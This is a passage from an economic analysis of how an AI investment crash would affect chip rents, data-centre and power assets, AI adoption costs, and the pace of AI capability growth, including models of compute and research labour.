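A crash would also reverse several causes of the shortage. Customers who are holding on to spare chips in case they can't get more would release them. AI labs that have been renewing old contracts might let them lapse. Memory would probably get cheaper, which would make new servers cheaper too. Much of the demand comes from AI companies that rent chips with investors' money, so the same loss of confidence could both cut demand and increase supply.

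AI companies charge for their models by the token, a small piece of text. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices plunged in 2026 while chip rents rose. Customers' token use grew much faster than their total spending. If AI companies keep paying more for chips and earning less per token, some will eventually have to rent fewer chips.

### How low could the price of a chip go?

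An H100's operating-cost floor is the money its owner would save each hour by switching it off. Here is a rough estimate.

| Cost | Assumption | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.275 kilowatts with a share of the server, plus 20% for cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.12 |
| Upkeep | Repairs, spare parts and staff at 4% a year of a $35,000 purchase price | $0.16 |
| Operating-cost floor | | $0.28 |

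Rents could fall by about 90 per cent from October's $2.74 an hour before it made sense to switch the chip off. Recovering its $35,000 price over five years would take another 80 cents an hour, before interest, but after a crash that money would be a sunk cost and wouldn't affect whether to keep the chip running.

The estimated floor would rise to 40 cents if electricity cost twice as much, or to about 44 cents if the owner found customers for only half the hours, because upkeep per rented hour would double. A neocloud that could stop renting its building would have a higher floor, because closing down would also save the rent. CoreWeave has leases of 15 years or more and couldn't easily do this, so it might keep renting out its chips at very low prices.

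### When would a new chip replace an old one?

At Goldman's figure of $80,500, a Rubin chip costs $2.49 an hour before interest, with its price spread over five years and the same assumptions for electricity and upkeep. An H100 costs 28 cents an hour to run. Where there is room and power for both, switching off the H100 is worthwhile only if the Rubin chip does more than about nine times as much work.

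The old chip is at greater risk if the site has no spare power. It then occupies a connection that a better chip could use, and the owner should compare their profits per kilowatt. With *p* as the price of an hour of H100 work, replacement pays if

(*kp* − 2.49) / 3.6 > (*p* − 0.28) / 1.53

where 3.6 and 1.53 are the kilowatts that each chip uses, including cooling.

| Price of an hour of H100 work | Work the new chip must do, compared with an H100 |
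|---|---|
| $2.74 | 3 times as much |
| $0.50 | 6 times as much |
| $0.28 | 9 times as much |

When chip rental prices are high and power is scarce, an owner may discard a working H100 because a new chip would earn more in its place. After a crash, the same H100 could run for years longer, because there would be little reason to buy a replacement while rental prices were low. This partly answers the worry that AI chips become obsolete too quickly to be useful after a crash.

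The new chip's price could fall as well. Nvidia has recently sold its products for about four times what they cost to make, so it could cut prices a lot and still cover its production costs. If the Rubin chip cost half as much, it would need to do only about five times the work of an H100 to replace one where power was plentiful. A crash could reduce the value of old chips by making new ones cheaper, but customers would benefit whether the old chips stayed in use or were replaced.

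Better software can get more work out of an old chip. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models, software and chips together can combine several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. For example, the Chinese lab DeepSeek designed parts of a model to suit the H100's generation of chips. If software doubled the H100's output, the floor for each unit of work would fall from 28 to 14 cents.

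Software can upgrade older chips much as new equipment upgraded fibre, but it often improves the latest chips at least as much, which leaves *k* the same or raises it. It also adds capacity to a market that already has too much. Kshirsagar counts this as a reason to expect hardware to lose value in a crash, but it benefits anyone who wants cheap computing.

### Would the power supply be worth having?

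Ben Thompson hopes the shortage of electricity for AI will lead to new power stations that outlast a crash. In late 2025 Microsoft and Amazon told investors that finding power, or buildings with power, was holding them back more than finding chips. US electricity generation had barely grown in two decades, and Thompson thought the AI boom might bring enough money and political pressure to change that. If investors then went bankrupt, later users would get electricity without paying for the power stations.

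Goldman projects $358 billion of spending on power from 2026 to 2031, less than 5 per cent of total spending on the build-out. At $2,500 per kilowatt, this would still buy about 143 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of America's generating capacity.

How much later users save depends on fuel costs. A gas power station that costs $2,500 per kilowatt and runs 80 per cent of the time needs to earn 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour to return 10 per cent a year on its cost. Fuel and upkeep might add 3.5 cents. If a new owner bought the station for a fifth of its cost, the price needed for its electricity would fall from 7.1 cents to 4.2 cents, or about 40 per cent. A solar farm has no fuel to buy, so the same discount would cut the price needed for its electricity by nearly 80 per cent. Thompson similarly singles out solar and nuclear power, but many AI developers are choosing gas because they can get it running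 sooner.

Cheap electricity would do little for AI while chips are scarce. Electricity accounts for 12 cents of the H100's $2.74 rent, so even free power would lower the price by only 4 per cent. Free power would lower the operating-cost floor by 43 per cent, which would matter more in a glut. The biggest gains might be in industries such as aluminium smelting, where electricity is a large part of the cost, or in inventions that nobody has tried because they use too much power.

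Nandlall (2026) suggests in *What will an AI crash look like?* that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply. They could use a power station only if lines connected it to other customers, so a plant that serves a single data centre and has no link to the grid would be worth much less. Many projects would also be unfinished when the money ran out, and a half-built power station can't supply electricity. A sudden loss of demand could also leave electricity customers paying some of the bills.

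A grid connection can save its next owner years of waiting, as the Bitcoin mines' connections did for AI companies. After an AI crash, connections would probably be cheaper than the mines' were, because fewer companies would want them. Their value would depend on whether factories, electric vehicles or another round of AI investment needed the power soon enough.

### Could anyone else use the buildings?

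Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* gives the example of an old mill that became a data centre. The power connection, pumps and pipes, access to water and room for heavy equipment mattered more than the walls. AI data centres would offer a new owner the same things.

Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, doubts that AI data centres would be as easy to reuse as fibre, because many are specialised and remote. The usual reply about remoteness is that most uses of AI tolerate distance. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a thousandth of a second, so a data centre 2,000 kilometres away adds only a fiftieth of a second to a round trip. Somebody who waits several seconds for an AI model's answer won't notice the delay. Distance matters even less to a company that is training a model or leaving an agent to work for hours.

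Greenstein's point about specialisation is harder to dismiss. A hall for the latest AI servers has liquid cooling and can supply more than 100 kilowatts to a single rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. A rack of ordinary servers needs perhaps a tenth of that. Ordinary servers would run well there, but much of the expensive cooling and electrical equipment would go unused. A building in a city might become offices or a warehouse, but few businesses need an enormous windowless hall in the countryside.

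A remote AI data centre would probably stay a data centre or stand empty. Another AI company could buy it cheaply, but its value would depend on demand for computing recovering. The power station next to it would have more possible customers if it had a good grid connection.

### What about chip factories?

Chip factories, or fabs, don't appear in the cost per gigawatt because buyers pay for them through the price of chips. Thompson values them partly for national security. The United States depends heavily on Taiwan for chips, and he doubts that companies would be building fabs in the US so soon without the boom. He also welcomes the experiments the boom has funded. The start-up Substrate wants to build a new kind of machine for printing chips, and Extropic has designed a chip that works with probabilities instead of ones and zeros. Both may fail, but investors would have been much less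 likely to fund them ten years earlier.

A fab can stay useful for decades, because cars and household appliances use chips with much older designs. Its high fixed costs also give its owner a strong reason to keep it busy in a slump. That could make new chips cheap after a crash, which may help later users more than second-hand H100s would.

Memory factories look especially useful. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounts for 63 per cent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Phones, computers and ordinary servers also need memory, and manufacturers can switch some production back to memory for these products. Memory has gone through many gluts, and each one made these products cheaper. The main doubt is whether prices would stay low, since three companies make most of the world's memory and have often cut production in a slump.

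### What would remain without the hardware?

Published research can outlast all of this equipment, as solar manufacturers' methods outlasted their factories. Thompson says anyone who wants an investment to pay off "literally forever" should put their hopes in invention. Some AI methods will become outdated quickly, as the techniques behind expert systems did, but later researchers can still build on them.

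Labs keep many of their best methods secret, so part of this knowledge exists only in unpublished code and in their employees' heads. A crash would send some of those employees to universities, start-ups and other industries, which could spread knowledge that a few companies had kept to themselves during the boom. But others would leave the field, and the skills of French workers who joined the 1990s technology boom went out of date unusually fast.

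Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They cost almost nothing to copy and never wear out, although a model's knowledge of the world gets out of date. Kshirsagar thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the research behind them could be this boom's equivalent of abandoned fibre. If a company with a closed model fails, however, the weights belong to its creditors, who might sell them to a competitor or keep them out of use.

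Old weights also make old chips more useful. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fit on two servers with eight chips each. Renting those 16 chips would cost about $44 an hour at October's price, or about $4.50 at the operating-cost floor. The new user would pay nothing towards training the model.

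## Would a crash speed up the adoption of AI?

Most people who use AI pay for a subscription or buy software with a model built in, rather than renting chips themselves. The company that sells the product pays an AI lab or a cloud company for the computing. If a crash halved chip rents, the price of most AI services would fall by much less than half, and the full cost of adopting AI would fall by an even smaller percentage.

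### How much of the saving would reach users?

Anthropic had to publish its costs before selling shares to the public. Computing and infrastructure took 55 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, based on the figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The share was falling quickly. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the June quarter, up from about 40 cents in early 2025, so computing took 48 per cent of revenue that quarter. This includes training new models, so answering customers' requests took a smaller share.

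Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to process claims with AI, and each claim would cost it $10: $2 for the AI service, $5 for employees to check the result, and $3 for software changes, training and mistakes. The table shows how a halving of chip rents would affect the insurer if it buys a closed model from an AI lab, and if a hosting company runs an open-weight model for it on rented chips. The 48 per cent comes from real accounts, and all the other figures are assumptions.

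| Step | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rents fall | 50% | 50% |
| Computing is 48% or 80% of the service's price | 24% | 40% |
| Half or none of the computing is on old contracts | 12% | 40% |
| The seller passes on 50% or 90% of its saving | 6% | 36% |
| The AI service is a fifth of the insurer's cost | 1.2% | 7.2% |

The cost of handling a claim falls to $9.88 with the closed model and $9.28 with the open-weight one. If the insurer's existing method costs $9.50, only the open-weight model is cheap enough to make switching worthwhile. Cheaper chips would matter much more to a company whose AI agents write software for hours with little checking, because the AI service might be most of the cost of that work.

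Old contracts may block less of the saving than the table implies. Lorica estimates that Anthropic has agreed to spend nearly $800 billion on computing over several years, and many of the deals are hard to escape. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A lab with too few customers would be in much the same position as Hadley's railway. It would have to pay for the computing whether or not anyone used it, so it might cut prices at its shareholders' expense.

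Prices also fall without a crash. Token prices plunged in 2026 while chip rents were rising, so cheaper chips can't have been the reason. Better software and competition between labs probably caused the drop. A crash would lead to faster adoption than a continued boom only if it lowered prices by more than software and competition would have during the boom, and it could weaken both.

### Are investors paying part of the bill?

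OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). It had costs of $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, excluding the $2.6 billion of shares it gave employees. If investors refused to cover such losses, OpenAI would have to cut its costs or raise its prices, and cheaper chips might not close the gap.

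Let *c* be a company's computing cost per dollar of revenue and *l* its loss per dollar of revenue. If the price of computing falls by a fraction *f* and nothing else changes, the company can break even at its old prices only if

*f* × *c* ≥ *l*.

OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue (*l* = 1.09). If computing makes up 70 per cent of its costs, which is a guess, it spends about $1.46 on computing for each dollar of revenue (*c* = 1.46), and the price of computing would have to fall by 75 per cent for it to break even. If the price only halved, OpenAI would still have costs of $1.36 for each dollar of revenue. It would then need to charge 36 per cent more to break even, assuming it lost no customers.

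This calculation probably overstates the risk of higher prices, because part of the loss comes from developing future models. A lab short of money could cut its research instead of raising prices.

Anthropic no longer needs investors to cover its running costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the June quarter, 8 per cent of revenue, after paying for training. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted margin of 11 per cent for the third quarter and says the company had $131 billion on hand. A crash could still hurt it if customers left before its computing contracts ended. Some of those customers are start-ups that pay for AI with their own investors' money, so some demand could disappear even though Anthropic charges enough to make a profit.

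Businesses would probably not face large price rises. OpenAI has been cutting the prices of its latest models to win business customers, who now provide more than half of its revenue, and it could lose them if it raised prices.

Free users are more exposed. OpenAI started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By August it expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. That is about 2 per cent of the $50 billion annualised revenue OpenAI reported in October. If investors stopped covering the rest of the cost of free accounts, OpenAI might show more advertisements or let people do less without a subscription. After a crash, a student with a free account could get less from AI even if a software company that rents chips got more.

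### Could AI companies keep the gains for themselves?

Kshirsagar doubts that a crash would spread the benefits of AI as widely as earlier crashes spread those of railways, electricity and fibre. A few owners gained control after those crashes too. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage. But Kshirsagar thinks AI companies could capture most of what their customers gain, which the earlier owners couldn't do.

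One reason is how the older industries charged. Railways set their rates by weight and distance, so a farmer who switched to a more valuable crop kept the extra income. Utilities charged by the kilowatt-hour, whether a factory used the power to make something new or ordinary. Regulators eventually limited these charges. Telecom carriers sold bandwidth and took no share of a website's revenue.

The owners also knew little about their customers' businesses. A utility could measure how much electricity a factory used but couldn't tell which process made the factory profitable. Even if the utility had known, it would have struggled to compete with its customers, because running a factory takes very different skills from running a power station.

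Kshirsagar argues that AI companies face none of these limits. No regulator caps the price of tokens, so a customer's bill can keep growing as the customer succeeds. The provider can see which applications use its models heavily and what kinds of request they send. It may also sell a product that competes with the customer's, as Microsoft and Google do in office software. Kshirsagar adds that customers depend more on AI models than they did on cloud computing, because a company that builds on somebody else's model is "renting cognition", while Netflix ran its own code on the computers it rented from Amazon.

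His argument raises doubts about the idea that bubbles help society. If AI companies can capture enough of their customers' gains, the investment may pay off and there may be no crash, but a few companies would keep most of the benefit. If there is a crash, he expects the chips to age too quickly to help newcomers, so the hyperscalers would stay in control.

The history supports Kshirsagar less than it first appears to. He says American railway regulation began in 1887 and had little effect for nearly two decades. Yet Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that in 1890 the railways kept only 7 per cent of the social return on their capital, so regulation can't be the main reason they kept so little. Competition between railways probably helped customers keep more of the gains, as did the railways' ignorance of what each customer could afford. AI customers might therefore also keep most of their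 gains without regulation if enough suppliers compete.

Charging by use doesn't by itself capture a customer's gains either. The Chinese lab Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company that earns $1,000 from those tokens pays the same as one that earns $20. To take more from the first company, Moonshot would have to charge it a higher price, which a rival could then undercut.

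Kshirsagar's argument about competition with customers is stronger. Anthropic supplies models to companies that make coding tools, and it also sells its own, Claude Code. It reaches many of its users through the hyperscalers, too. Online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But because Anthropic sells through all three, it is less dependent on Amazon than Kshirsagar suggests when he describes labs as subordinate partners in hyperscalers' coalitions.

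Customers can also switch suppliers, and often do. Models that Anthropic released in the six months before September brought in more than 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, which suggests that few customers stay with an old model out of habit. Mowshowitz thinks the company's growth slowed that quarter partly because OpenAI had a strong new model. No lab can easily overcharge while customers behave like this, but a crash that left only one or two leading labs would make overcharging much easier.

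### Would open-weight models keep prices down?

Kshirsagar sees open-weight models as the best answer to his worry. Any company with enough chips can run one, so no single owner controls the price.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to companies that won't use Chinese models. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average delay of four months since January 2026.

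These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that they trail by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Private tests are probably a better guide to how well a model will handle unfamiliar work for a business.

Open-weight models already limit what closed labs can charge, but they aren't always cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found Chinese models far cheaper to use. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, so other companies can now offer the same model for less. These companies would compete mainly on price, so if a crash made chips cheap,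 most of the saving should reach their customers.

Even a ten-month delay hardly matters to a hospital that needs three years to approve and install new software. It matters more to software developers, and Anthropic's revenue from its newest models shows that many customers will pay to avoid it. Open-weight models are therefore more likely to spread AI to new users after a crash than to take the most demanding customers from closed labs.

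Someone still has to pay to develop new open-weight models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks, but argues that the models' long-term future depends more on economics than on ability. After a crash, Moonshot might struggle to raise money, and Amazon might decide that releasing a free model was an easy expense to cut. Users would keep the models they had already downloaded, so an insurer could go on processing claims with Kimi K3.1 Pro for years, even if nobody released a better open-weight model.

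### Who would own the data centres?

A fall in share prices wouldn't force Microsoft to sell its data centres cheaply, because it could pay for them with income from its other businesses. It would cut the price of renting its chips only if some were idle, and even then it could use them for its own products or stop buying new ones until demand caught up.

*The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, takes a more hopeful view. It calls the boom a "productive bubble" and expects the infrastructure to outlast the companies that paid for it, as railways and fibre did. It also argues that big technology companies keep investing because falling behind could destroy them, while investing too much would only cost them money. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because if the biggest investors can afford their losses, they will keep most of the infrastructure.

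Neoclouds are much more likely than hyperscalers to go bankrupt, because they borrowed heavily and have few other sources of income. Their lenders could take the chips, but banks don't want to run data centres, so they would probably sell the equipment or let the company carry on with smaller debts. A neocloud with smaller debts could afford to undercut the hyperscalers.

If lenders did sell, hyperscalers would have the most cash to buy with. Utilities and infrastructure funds might prefer to buy the power supply and buildings. Few new companies could afford to buy. Columbia Ventures bought a transatlantic cable for $18 million, but an AI data centre of one gigawatt, built for $47 billion, would still cost $9.4 billion at a fifth of the price. A start-up would be far more likely to rent a few hundred chips by the hour than to buy a bankrupt site.

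Bankruptcies alone wouldn't make those chips cheap to rent. Suppose neoclouds that own 10 of every 100 chips fail. If the other 90 chips are busy, whoever buys the 10 can charge the going rate. If 20 of the 90 are idle, every owner has a reason to cut prices, and would have one even without the bankruptcies.

### What else holds businesses back?

Even if computing were free, the insurer would still have most of its costs, because it would have to check the results and change how its staff work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than technical progress does. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether computer simulations could shorten drug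 testing. That would require cheap computing, but regulators would also have to accept the results.

Kapoor and colleagues stated this view when announcing a new research organisation, so it is the organisation's starting position, not a finding. But the view fits the history of electric motors, which raised productivity most after factories had rearranged their machines.

Liability slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI adoption in such fields lags decades behind invention. One of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on real patients, it missed about two-thirds of cases, so a lower price would not have justified relying on it.

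Cheap computing can sometimes replace other costs. Suppose a second model could check each of the insurer's claims for $2 and save $1.50 of an employee's time. That isn't worth doing at today's price, but it would be at $1. If the check also reduced errors, the insurer might face fewer legal claims. The benefit of cheap chips could therefore be larger than the table shows, if regulators and courts accept one model checking another.

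Further price cuts may also increase AI use less than past ones have. Lorica points out that software developers, who took up AI early, are unusual customers, because companies write more software when it gets cheaper to write. But an insurer doesn't get more claims when it can process them more cheaply.

### Do recessions speed up adoption?

A severe crash could cause a recession, which would both discourage and encourage adoption. In a recession, businesses have less money to spend on new technology, but they also have more reason to save on labour, and they lose less by interrupting production when orders are low.

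Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found evidence for the second effect in a 2018 study of American job advertisements. After the recession of 2007–09, employers raised their skill requirements more in cities where the recession had been worse. The difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. It was largest in routine office work and went along with higher investment in equipment, which suggests that employers had reorganised the work around new technology.

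Diego Anzoategui, Diego Comin, Mark Gertler and Joseba Martinez reached a less encouraging result in 2019. They followed 26 production technologies in Britain and the United States and found that each spread more slowly when the economy was weak. Both studies can be right, because a recession may push some companies to automate routine work while most put off buying anything new.

An AI crash might favour adoption more than an ordinary recession would. Furman's simulation implies only a mild slowdown, so most businesses could still afford to invest, and they would find it easier to hire engineers who had lost jobs at AI companies. The telecom crash is an encouraging precedent because broadband kept spreading quickly, but broadband customers were mostly buying from established companies. A business needs to believe that an AI start-up will survive before rebuilding its work around the start-up's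 product, so it would have good reason to wait after a crash.

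## Would a crash speed up or slow down AI capability?

An AI lab needs a great deal of computing power to develop a better model, whereas an insurer can adopt one that already exists. A crash would make existing chips cheaper and lead companies to order fewer new ones. Labs that still had money would gain at first, but after a while they would have fewer chips than if the boom had continued.

The chips that matter most for AI capability are those that provide R&D compute, the computing power labs use to train models and run research experiments rather than to answer customers' requests. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, point out that before the final training run for a new model, labs run experiments at various sizes, generate artificial training data and train models they never release.

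### How long would cheap chips help?

If rents fall by a factor of *p*, a lab with a fixed budget can rent *p* times as many chips. It gets this gain only once. Let *g*₀ be the yearly growth rate of its compute during the boom and *g*₁ the slower rate after the crash. The lab's lead over where it would have been in a continued boom shrinks by *g*₀ − *g*₁ every year, so it disappears after

*t* = ln(*p*) / (*g*₀ − *g*₁) years.

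Suppose rents halve, and the lab's compute had been growing fourfold each year but now grows only 1.3-fold. The lab gains ln 2, or 0.69, and then loses ln 4 − ln 1.3, or 1.12, each year. Its lead is gone in about seven months, and from then on it falls further and further behind. These are illustrations with other numbers:

| Fall in rents | Lab's budget | Compute growth per year, before and after | How long the lead lasts |
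|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Unchanged | 4× and 1.3× | 7 months |
| 50% | Unchanged | 2.2× and 1.3× | 16 months |
| 90% | Unchanged | 4× and 1.3× | 2 years |
| 50% | Halved | 4× and 1.3× | No lead |

The 2.2 is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of how fast OpenAI's stock of compute was growing, based on OpenAI's spending. A 90 per cent fall would take the rent of an H100 roughly to the floor set by its operating cost, so even an extreme price collapse would help for only about two years if growth had been fourfold.

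The lab's extra chips also have to come from someone else. While every chip is in use, a lab can expand only by outbidding other users. After a crash, it could take over chips from a failed start-up, which would move computing power into research without increasing the total. The leading labs could gain compute this way because, according to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably goes to other users. But the labs were already increasing their share during the boom, using their growing revenue and funding to buy compute faster than the rest of the world.

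### What would slower compute growth do to capability?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the AI is expected to succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter because the AI has to succeed more often. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security.

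Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how this measure would respond if compute grew more slowly. They start with two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

In the first equation, *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute used for training, and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. Doubling *A* is as good as doubling the number of chips used for training. The second describes how algorithms improve. Labs make faster progress if they have more compute for experiments, *E*, but new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. A larger *β* means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger *λ* means extra experiments help more.

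If *E* stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly. To keep improving at a constant percentage rate, they need ever more experiments. In the long run, the growth rate of *A* is *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

growth rate of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of R&D compute

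where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 per cent. From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that *γ* was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *γ* is constant by comparing models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If *γ* is constant, a log-log graph of the horizon against training compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. This rose to 95 per cent after they adjusted for Meta training its small and large models on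 the same amount of data, which wasn't the most efficient use of the chips.

The evidence is limited, as they admit. They used only two families and inferred many of the horizons from scores on other tests, and the line flattened a little at the top. But their slope of about 0.45 gives a useful idea of the size of the one-off gain. If rents halved and a lab doubled its training compute, its horizon would lengthen by about 37 per cent.

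For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own plans for spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. Compared with simply extending the old trend, they found these delays:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

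A slowdown would delay harder milestones for longer because more of the progress towards them would come after it began. If the line flattens as compute grows, the one-week milestone would come seven years late instead of two.

OpenAI's plans didn't include a crash, which could slow compute growth sooner and by more. The time horizon is also now doubling slightly faster than the every seven months they used. In January METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228, more than doubling the number of long tasks, and put the long-run doubling time at 196 days. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.3-fold a year, the equation implies that the doubling time would rise to 2.8 years. Twice as much training compute would bring an immediate gain worth only about three months of progress at the recent pace.

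The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Since May, METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

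### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in algorithms depends on experimental compute and not on research labour. Under that assumption, adding a million AI researchers would not help a lab improve its algorithms faster unless it also got more chips. The assumption therefore rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without extra chips.

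They also account for human researchers. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But AI agents can add research labour much faster than hiring can. On the same estimates, if compute stopped growing after growing fourfold a year, research labour would have to grow about 28-fold a year to keep the horizon growing as fast as before.

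The best evidence that AI now provides a lot of research labour is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

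*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. That suggests the link between compute growth and progress has weakened since Whitfill and colleagues wrote their paper. But the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

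Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much credit. When researchers can test ideas faster, their lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. If Anthropic did this, he calculates, AI caused less than half of the acceleration. He uses an equation in which the speed of software progress depends on research labour, *L*, and R&D compute, *R*:

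speed ∝ *L*^0.55 × *R*^0.45

A lab could double its speed by using 3.5 times as much labour with the same number of chips, or by doubling both labour and compute. If a crash followed the boom, a lab that had added only labour could keep its doubled speed as long as it kept its chips. A lab that had doubled both would fall from 2 to about 1.5 times its original speed if it lost the additional compute. A lab that lost half of its R&D compute would need about 76 per cent more labour to make up for it.

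People disagree about how much labour AI adds. In a July analysis, METR (2026) published a guess that progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the increase would have to be closer to tenfold, because faster research improves algorithms but doesn't by itself add training compute, and because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase. They may be overestimating, since the July analysis gives several reasons why AI-written code could look more valuable than it is. For example, AI may write much longer code than a person would for the same purpose, or code that nobody would otherwise have thought worth writing.

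OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments would suggest.

OpenAI gave more detail in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

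These results are much less impressive than forecasts based on benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time with the length implied by benchmark scores. The benchmark-based figure was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is a good reason not to assume that agents can take over whole research projects, but they don't need to do so to save a lab a lot of compute.

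AI agents could save compute by choosing better experiments. If a lab's researchers found one improvement in every ten experiments, and AI agents found one in every five of the same size, the lab would need half as much experimental compute for each improvement. That would help its experiments as much as halving chip rents.

Agents that monitor training runs can also save compute. Suppose a fifth of a lab's experimental compute goes on runs that fail, and the lab usually notices the failures only at the end. If agents caught every failure halfway through, the lab would save a tenth of its experimental compute. Better algorithms would also let it do more with the chips it had left.

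AI systems that do research need chips too, though. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) found that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Cheap chips after a crash would make this AI labour cheaper. Earlier slumps didn't offer that advantage, since telecom engineers didn't get cheaper when fibre did. But if the number of chips is fixed, a lab that uses more of them to run AI researchers has fewer left for those researchers' experiments.

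Some ideas are also clearly useful only on large models. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Its value wasn't obvious in 2019, when researchers tested it mainly on small models and memory wasn't a big problem, but it became very useful as models grew. Epoch AI suggests that a handful of ideas like this may account for much of the measured progress in algorithms, and that better training data may account for much of the rest. If so, labs with a fixed number of chips would run out of improvements from such ideas, however many AI researchers they had.

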